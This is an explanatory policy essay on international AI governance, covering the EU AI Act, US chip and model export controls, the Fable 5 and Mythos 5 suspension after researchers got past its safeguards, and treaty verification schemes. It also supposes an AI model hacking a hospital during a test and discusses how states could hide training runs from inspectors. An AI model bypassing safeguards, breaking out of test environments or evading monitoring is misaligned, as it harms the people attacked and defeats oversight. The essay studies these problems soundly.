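The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can update the number without a new law. Developers of these models must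 test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice to explain how developers could meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among those that signed it in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

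The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros, while the maximum under California's SB 53 is 1 million dollars. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge them by the fines it has imposed.

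In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and many companies had complained about the cost. The delay did not cover the duties for the most capable models.

The part of the forecast that Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about cannot be checked before the end of 2027. The rules now in force are for general-purpose models, which the draft they studied barely covered. For these models, the signatures on the code are some evidence of a Brussels effect, because a company that tests a model to comply with EU rules has also tested it for customers in Tokyo. But several of these companies already tested their models and published safety plans before the Act required it, so the EU rules cannot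 be the only reason they do so.

Other governments have copied parts of the law. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also puts special duties on AI with a high impact on people's lives. Colorado took a similar approach in a 2024 law but has since replaced it.

Like other rules on sales, the Act does little to regulate a model before its release. If an unreleased model breaks into a hospital's computers in Lyon during a test in California, European prosecutors may have a case, but the Act gives the Commission little power over the test itself.

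### American control through chips

The United States has power over companies that sell nothing there but need its technology. Since October 2022, it has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Ball thinks the controls worked reasonably well but kept expanding. The Biden administration described its approach as a "small yard" of restricted products behind a "high fence". Within about two years, it had written the AI Diffusion Rule to stop smuggling and other evasion. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips and large data centres in most of the world.

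The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the same document set up the worldwide licensing rule for remote access to chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a supplier knows that the company using the chips has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit of roughly 760 H100s is a combined "total processing performance" of 12 million. This score multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

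The US control still applies to a chip after it is sold. If a Norwegian company buys 5,000 H100s to model the weather and two years later rents 1,000 of them to the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company, it needs a US licence, even though the chips haven't moved and neither party is American or based in China. It would also need one to train a model on that scale for a Chinese company and hand over the result, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier must presume that the use is forbidden, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

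The US government can enforce a licensing requirement abroad without a foreign court by restricting future chip exports to operators that have no licence. For a data centre that will need new chips every few years, that could be worse than a large fine.

The rule may be vulnerable in American courts. The Commerce Department had previously advised that merely providing computing power was not subject to export controls, since nothing is shipped to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Enforcing the rule also takes staff. Ball wrote in 2025 that the department's export-control bureau lacked the money and modern computer systems for its existing work. The bureau now also has to check who rents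 chips all over the world.

These controls have affected who gets computing power more than how carefully they use it. A licence depends on the customer's nationality, not on whether the customer tests its models. The government could in principle offer licences to companies that accept safety conditions, which would make the controls a way to prevent accidents. As it stands, the policy may slow Chinese developers without making them more careful. According to Ball, even its supporters tend to agree that it won't stop China from building frontier models. They hope to limit how widely China can use them.

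American export controls could eventually destroy their own leverage. Each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, and Ball considers it inevitable that an alternative will emerge. American export law could not then restrict a data centre filled with Chinese chips.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls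 this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. This is an extreme case of Bradford's last condition, because the company could not separate its foreign customers from its American ones.

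The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the models were. A report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, triggered the export controls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more powerful version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the method exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws.

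If Anthropic is right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used the Chinese model instead. If the administration is right, the order closed a dangerous gap in three days, faster than any treaty body could have. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the government did not publish its letter.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests the government might have used to decide whether to restrict a model. It could restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, which might cover nearly every frontier model. The narrower test avoids pointless restrictions, but officials need to know what every rival model can do. The broader test is easier to apply and lets a government act before a capability has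 spread too widely to contain. Hoefer objects that officials were choosing between the tests implicitly, one case at a time, with no published standard.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company had also committed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

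The government thus obtained safety promises that no American statute on frontier models required. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A national government can act quickly this way, but private letters give other companies little idea of what they must do to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic itself asked for a durable and transparent process, with legal rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

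### Promises to the White House

The administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials finished a framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline but would not say whether they would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

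On 29 September, Trump signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check these controls, and an outside auditor would assess whether they worked. Both would report to an independent committee of the company's board.

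The promise about hacking directly addresses that summer's incidents. If the companies keep it, it will protect Australians as well as Americans, since an agent that stays inside its test environment can't reach a computer in either country. In that respect, a national arrangement can provide a global public good.

But the accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text names no common auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor may accept what another's would reject. Like Ball's proposal, the plan uses private auditors, but it has no public commission to license them and no legal protection to reward companies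 for taking part. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that some of the promised steps were things the companies already did or had promised before.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also aim to hold the first board committee meetings by the end of January. Outsiders will then at least be able to ask whether each company has an auditor, though the reports may stay private.

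An earlier set of promises shows how much these arrangements depend on who is president. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments on testing and security from leading AI companies. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 of the signatories whether they would keep them, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). The 2026 accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law, which would better protect them from a change of government or attitude.

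### China's domestic rules

China has no single AI law and regulates AI through a series of specific measures. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and rules on synthetic media in January 2023. Rules on generative AI, which include registration and security assessments, followed that August. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added general support for AI safety and ethics. These rules give the government strong control over what Chinese users see, and it can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. But the generative AI rules exempt companies and laboratories that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they do little about a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory or a model that a company offers only outside mainland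 China.

### What stays out of reach

A developer that sells nothing in a country and buys nothing from it has no reason to obey its laws. Nearly all frontier developers want American chips, so few are in that position with the United States, but many are with smaller countries. No government can control a model's weights once they have been published.

Other governments can also retaliate. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The next month, China announced controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It applied them even to some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, using the American technique of controlling foreign companies through an essential input. After trade talks, the United States suspended its security rule for a year to get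 China to suspend its controls for the same period. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that the American suspension covered companies from every country, not just Chinese ones.

The EU is also exposed to this kind of pressure. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Under Bradford's theory, the firm in the earlier example complies because leaving Europe would cost it 20 and complying would cost it 5. But if the firm's home government threatens tariffs that would cost European exporters 30, Brussels may drop the rule even though the firm would have obeyed it.

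Other countries have to live with rules they did not make. Under the November rule, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need American licences for advanced chips because Washington considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month, so a Brazilian company may wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same city doesn't have to. The Brazilian company can send comments to the Commerce Department until 19 January 2027, but it can't vote out the officials who read them. The Brazilian government risks trade restrictions if Washington decides that it tolerates evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

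In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation to an AI summit in India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarises his message as a rejection of global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty" based on American technology. Four months later, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said it showed why Europe needed its own AI.

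A country that follows their advice would be safer from American decisions, but it would make the risks of AI harder to govern through national law. If France, India and Brazil each build frontier models on chips that Washington doesn't control, each will have to pass and enforce its own good laws, and the most careless could put all the others at risk.

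## What would a binding global regime look like, and could it be checked?

A treaty on advanced AI could hold every country with frontier developers to the same minimum rules, so that no government had to rely on the others to pass good laws of their own. No such treaty exists, but researchers have designed several, which differ in whom they would inspect, how they would punish violations and how much AI development they would allow.

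Some of the proposed institutions would not bind anyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to the technology, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and AI models to study. Only the fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, comes close to being a regulator. It would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues doubt that its standards could easily keep up with the technology, and do not settle how to persuade countries to take part.

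### Certifying countries

To address the question of participation, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, as international bodies already do in aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

The organisation would first write minimum standards with national regulators. In one version, a certified country would have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer, and it would have to account for every advanced chip it bought.

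The organisation would then audit each country to see whether it had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so OpenAI would show its models to American officials rather than foreign inspectors. This is meant to reassure governments that fear espionage. A country with too few experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

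If a country failed its audit, the members would stop importing products made with its AI and stop exporting advanced chips and models to it. Aviation works in a similar way. The United Nations aviation agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground their planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of the UN agency's standards.

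Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so each member might leave it to the others to impose them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification. Suppose Japan would lose 3 units of trade by cutting off a country that had failed certification, but 50 units of trade with the other members if it refused and lost its own certificate. It will then impose the ban. But if a few large markets left the regime, the remaining members would lose less by leaving too, and the regime could unravel.

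Small countries would have strong reasons to join, including access to large markets and help with monitoring. The threat of losing market access is weaker against the United States and China, which have large markets at home. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it would also be hard to apply to software. A customs officer can recognise an aircraft, but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox. The regime would leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

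### Inspections in return for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes sending inspectors to data centres. The initials stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons.

His plan begins with domestic law. A developer would have to notify its government before a frontier training run and, eventually, show in advance that the run was acceptably safe. Auditors would check the largest data centres, and regulators could block a model's release until independent testers had examined it. An International AI Agency would then make the national rules consistent, monitor compliance and help other countries benefit from AI.

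A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept the agency. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Countries could not rely on stockpiles for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. The supply of chips is also easier to control than that of nuclear equipment. Each of the nuclear goods that exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield thinks a registry of chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

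Belfield's plan, unlike the current American export controls, would make access to chips depend on safety, and China could in principle regain access by accepting inspections. But he thought the agency would more likely start with American allies and without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of espionage. While China stayed out, the agreement would do little to make Chinese developers more careful. His fourth proposal, a joint project by the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training runs, has the same weakness, though he hoped for agreements with adversaries later.

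### Banning the largest training runs

Both of these plans would let frontier development continue under supervision. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, drafted an agreement to stop that development. They wanted to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, before it is safe.

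*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the main parts of the draft. States would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory so that only those data centres received them. They would also restrict research that made the limit less effective, such as work on training a model across many small sites. People could keep using existing models.

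MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of those above 10^22, and cover clusters as small as 16 H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Belfield estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the threshold for the ban. Two other proposals examined in the paper set that threshold at 10^27, a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

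Such wide disagreement is possible because compute is only a rough guide to danger. A treaty would ideally ban unsafe models, but governments would need an agreed way to identify them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute limits as a substitute because the science of AI safety cannot yet reliably tell which models are unsafe.

The draft focuses on training because a finished model is much harder to control. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that it had kept no copy.

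### Non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly?

Great powers would judge any of these plans partly by how it would affect their military position. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three kinds of regime on this basis in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*.

Under non-proliferation, a few powers would keep the most advanced AI, stop it from spreading and agree on how to use it. Other countries would get some of the benefits, for example by using models those powers run. Compliance would be comparatively easy to check, since tracking chips across borders is less intrusive than monitoring what a state does with them. Cheating would also matter less, because the tenth country to acquire a powerful weapon changes the balance of power less than the first. But the powers that had the technology could continue to race each other, so non-proliferation would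 be enough only if the incentive to take dangerous risks faded as AI improved.

Verified limits would bind the great powers too, but inspectors would have to discover cheating early enough for other states to stop it. Suppose a secret project needs six months to produce a system that would change the balance of power, and other states need three months to shut it down. Inspectors would then have to find the project within its first three months. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear case in which major powers had limited the development of a powerful military technology that they could not replace with another. And a limit might keep several rivals equally close to a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

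An international monopoly would put the most advanced AI, or the hardware needed to build it, under a single international body. An American government report proposed this for nuclear energy in 1946, after concluding that a system based on inspections offered "no prospect of security". The plan failed, but Emery-Xu and colleagues think the idea deserves consideration for AI because it would make cheating easier to recognise. An inspector who finds 50,000 advanced chips under a limit has to work out what they are computing, whereas under a monopoly simply having that many would be a violation for anyone but the international body. They also suggest building the body's facilities where any major power could destroy them, so that no country could seize and keep them.

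A monopoly would concentrate enormous power, and a government that captured the body could use it against everyone else. It would also be a drastic change, because the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would have to hand over much of it or somehow make it unfit for frontier training. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not recommend a monopoly over the alternatives, and conclude that it is too early to tell which of the three is most feasible.

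### What inspectors could see

All these plans depend on controlling compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the argument by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and other researchers that compute has three useful properties. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that a government can keep someone from getting it. A seller can refuse to ship a chip, whereas an algorithm can spread as a file. It is also quantifiable, so a treaty can set a numerical limit.

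Cloud companies could do some of the checking. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already record which chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected, for billing and detecting fraud. Software can recognise AI training from signals such as these, power use and network traffic. In tests on ten types of model, it was right 95% of the time. But Ansari found no systematic tests against customers who disguise their work, and a customer could split a training run among several providers. Providers could report independently on customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware, but Google would be reporting on itself.

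Inspectors also have to find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, which use around 10 megawatts and need large cooling towers or chillers. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The 10,000-chip figure comes from this single piece of public research, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government tried to hide it.

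Sales records are another way to look for hidden computing power. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Small companies are probably using most of these for ordinary work, but investigators enforcing a treaty would have to confirm that.

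New chips are much easier to follow. They depend on TSMC, three companies that make fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If members tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips mainly when the treaty began. An early agreement would be easier to check than a late one because there would be fewer old chips to find.

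### Checking a training run without seeing its secrets

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know what it is being used for. A power meter shows that the chips are busy, but by itself it can't distinguish training a banned model from simulating the climate. Inspectors could find out by examining the code, data and weights, but companies and armies want to keep these secret, and an inspector who copied the weights would have the model.

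Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe ways around this. In one, the developer declares what its chips have computed. A small cluster that both sides have secured then repeats randomly chosen parts of the work, and software reports whether the results match, without revealing their content. Sensors in the data centre measure signals such as power use to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

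The cluster could check a training run by repeating only a random sample of its parts. If a developer had falsified 1% of the parts and the cluster repeated 300, it would have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one false part (1 − 0.99^300). This would expose the developer only if the false part failed the test, and researchers still need to learn how to detect code and data designed to pass it.

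Baker and colleagues found six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these fairly soon, but it is hard to know how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and threatened anyone who talked. The other three rely on security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A determined state could probably get around these until they have been studied and tested much more.

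Some of that research has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides could trust to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but the device is still only a design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip to study whether the electric current a chip draws can confirm what its operator says it is doing. For a treaty, this method would need to work across thousands of chips whose owner might be trying to deceive the inspectors.

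Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. They include meters inside chips that count operations, and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. By one estimate, secure features inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

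If the other methods failed, a country could switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would reveal no secrets, but the country could not use those chips at all, even to run models that the treaty allowed. Inspectors would also need access, and Barnett warns that states may refuse to let them into military data centres. A rival would then have to take the state's word for what was inside.

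### What a fixed threshold catches after three years

Even perfect inspections would become less useful if developers could build dangerous models with fewer and fewer chips. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho estimated that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year. Ho was 80% confident that the figure lay between twofold and fiftyfold, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy".

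Other estimates vary as widely. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be sixtyfold. These estimates concern the compute needed to train a model. The price of running one is also falling, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) documents, but that affects who can afford to use a model, not whether a limit on training applies to its developer.

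Suppose governments decide that a certain ability is dangerous and that training a model with it takes 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the training would occupy roughly 3,250 chips for 90 days. The table shows what training a model with the same ability would require three years later.

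| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10^24 | About 400 |
| Tenfold | 10^22 | 3 |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10^19 | Less than 1 (one chip would take about two days) |

A threshold that stayed at 10^25 would miss the dangerous model in all three cases. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the threshold would catch only models that would have taken 10^28 operations with the original methods. MIRI's draft would do better at first because its limits are lower. But 10^22 is where its monitoring of training runs begins, and three H100s are well below the 16 that bring a cluster under the agreement. The calculation may underestimate the hardware a violator would need, since a few chips might not have enough memory to train a large model. Barnett notes that a treaty could also limit the memory of unmonitored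 clusters.

A fixed threshold works better for supervising the leading developers. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. If that continued for three years, the largest runs would be 125 times bigger and still far above the threshold. A licensing system like that of Trager and colleagues would therefore continue to cover the most capable new models, but would miss developers who reached today's level later with less compute. Those developers are a bigger problem for a ban, because it is meant to stop everyone from reaching a dangerous level.

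The same figures give a rough idea of how long satellites could help enforce a ban. Suppose the first dangerous model would take 10^27 operations to train, or about 325,000 H100s running for 90 days. Satellites can reliably find sites with at least 10,000 chips, so the number needed would have to fall by a factor of 32 before they might miss the site. That would take five years if the computation required halved every year, 18 months if it fell tenfold a year and 11 months if it fell fiftyfold. A violator willing to train for a whole year would need only about a quarter as many chips, so satellites would become unreliable sooner. Even five years is less time than secure chips would take to develop and spread.

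A treaty might slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress may come from using more compute, because some of the most important inventions help large models more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. If training runs stopped growing, developers would no longer get these extra gains. But Ho thinks much of the progress may come from better data, including text that existing models write to train new ones. A ban on large training runs would not stop people from producing such text as long as they could still use existing models.

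Governments could also lower the threshold every year, but they would have far more places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smaller clusters would also belong to universities, hospitals and ordinary companies, which would have to accept inspections even though they had no interest in building frontier AI.

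This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as hardware. Governments might have to track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Barnett thinks this might be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. That safeguard would weaken as AI took over more of the research, because a secret programme would need fewer scientists. Inspectors would then have to watch what existing models were doing as well as what people were training. There are already signs that AI speeds up programming at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to the company's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

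## What are the objections to setting the rules in one global body?

Some people would oppose having one global body write the rules even if inspectors could check every data centre. The body might choose the wrong rules, weaken them to win members, ignore voters, or use its power for other purposes.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of other international bodies and identified six considerations. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single institution oversees a set of AI issues. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, sets most of the rules for world trade, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

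| Consideration | Which way it points | A case they use |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For one body | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules |
| Cost of taking part | For one body | Overlapping environmental agreements strain the staff and budgets of poorer states |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
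| Breadth against depth | Against | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping, or choosing the body most likely to give the desired answer | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO |
| Coordination between policies | Either | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades |

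### The same mistake everywhere

The argument that American states can learn from each other's laws also applies to countries. Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in an essay for the Cato Institute that a world government would have little chance to learn this way because there would be no other states.

A near-universal treaty can spread one mistake around the world. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-destroying chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree to phase them down. Cihon and colleagues blame fragmentation, since no authority could make the ozone and climate treaties consistent, but the ozone treaty's wide membership also helped spread the mistake.

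Suppose ten countries each write a safety rule, and each has an independent 20% chance of getting it badly wrong. On average two will fail, and the chance that at least one fails is 89%. If all ten share one rule that is just as likely to be wrong, the average is still two, but there is a 20% chance that all ten fail and an 80% chance that none does.

When the harm stays within one country, separate rules are better, because countries with bad rules can copy the others. But if one country's failure endangers every country, as when thieves steal the weights of a dangerous model, the shared rule cuts the chance of disaster from 89% to 20%. The real difference would be smaller, because governments copy each other's mistakes.

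A global minimum standard, like a federal floor in the United States, would let members try stricter rules and compare the results. It would not let them test whether the minimum itself is too strict. If a treaty banned a harmless kind of medical model, patients everywhere would lose its benefits, and no member could show that the ban was unnecessary, because none could allow the model.

### What 193 governments can agree on

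A rule that needs every country's agreement can be no stricter than the least willing country will accept. Suppose five countries would accept compulsory waits of up to 90, 60, 60, 10 and 0 days before a developer releases a new frontier model. All five couldn't agree on any wait, but the first three could agree on 60 days. The United Nations has this problem on a larger scale. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the UN's universal membership gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

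Governments disagreed widely about AI regulation in their speeches at the UN in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's president promised not to regulate pre-emptively and offered companies tax incentives. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them.

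However, a rule on frontier developers can be effective without Argentina's consent. If the two countries with nearly all the developers would accept 60 days, they can make a useful agreement by themselves. If one of them would accept none, a treaty between the two will be as ineffective as a treaty among 193. In the Paris agreement, for example, negotiators relied on national pledges with few legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the US later left anyway.

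Having more members may slow negotiations without making the resulting agreement less ambitious. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months but agreed on a cut of 38%. The delay would matter more for AI than for tariffs. If governments began negotiating an AI treaty now and took as long as they did with the Kyoto Protocol, it would enter into force in late 2037.

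One way round this is to start with a few willing countries and strict rules, and add members later. Cihon and colleagues note that the trade and ozone agreements both gained members and became stricter over time.

### Whose risk, and whose vote?

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose releasing a medical model a year early would save 20,000 lives in a country with few doctors and 200 in a country with many. The early release would also bring each country a small chance of a disaster, with an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. The first country should release the model and the second should wait, so a single release date would be wrong for one of them. Nigeria's vice president made a similar point at the UN, citing AI's potential for healthcare and farming and saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

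But if a release in the first country exposes the second to the same danger, people in the second face 1,000 expected deaths without having had a vote. The argument from democracy then supports an international rule, because it favours national choice only when the people who bear the risk are the ones who choose it.

A global body would also be remote from voters. Somin points out that a single vote hardly ever decides an election, so most people have little reason to study policy. He expects them to understand even less about a world government. They also could not move away from a badly run world government, as they can from a country.

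Both points apply more to a world government than to a specialist agency. Few voters would follow a global AI agency's work, but few follow their national nuclear regulator's work either, and governments could still appoint and remove the agency's leaders. Moving abroad also offers little protection against an engineered pandemic.

### Countries without frontier developers

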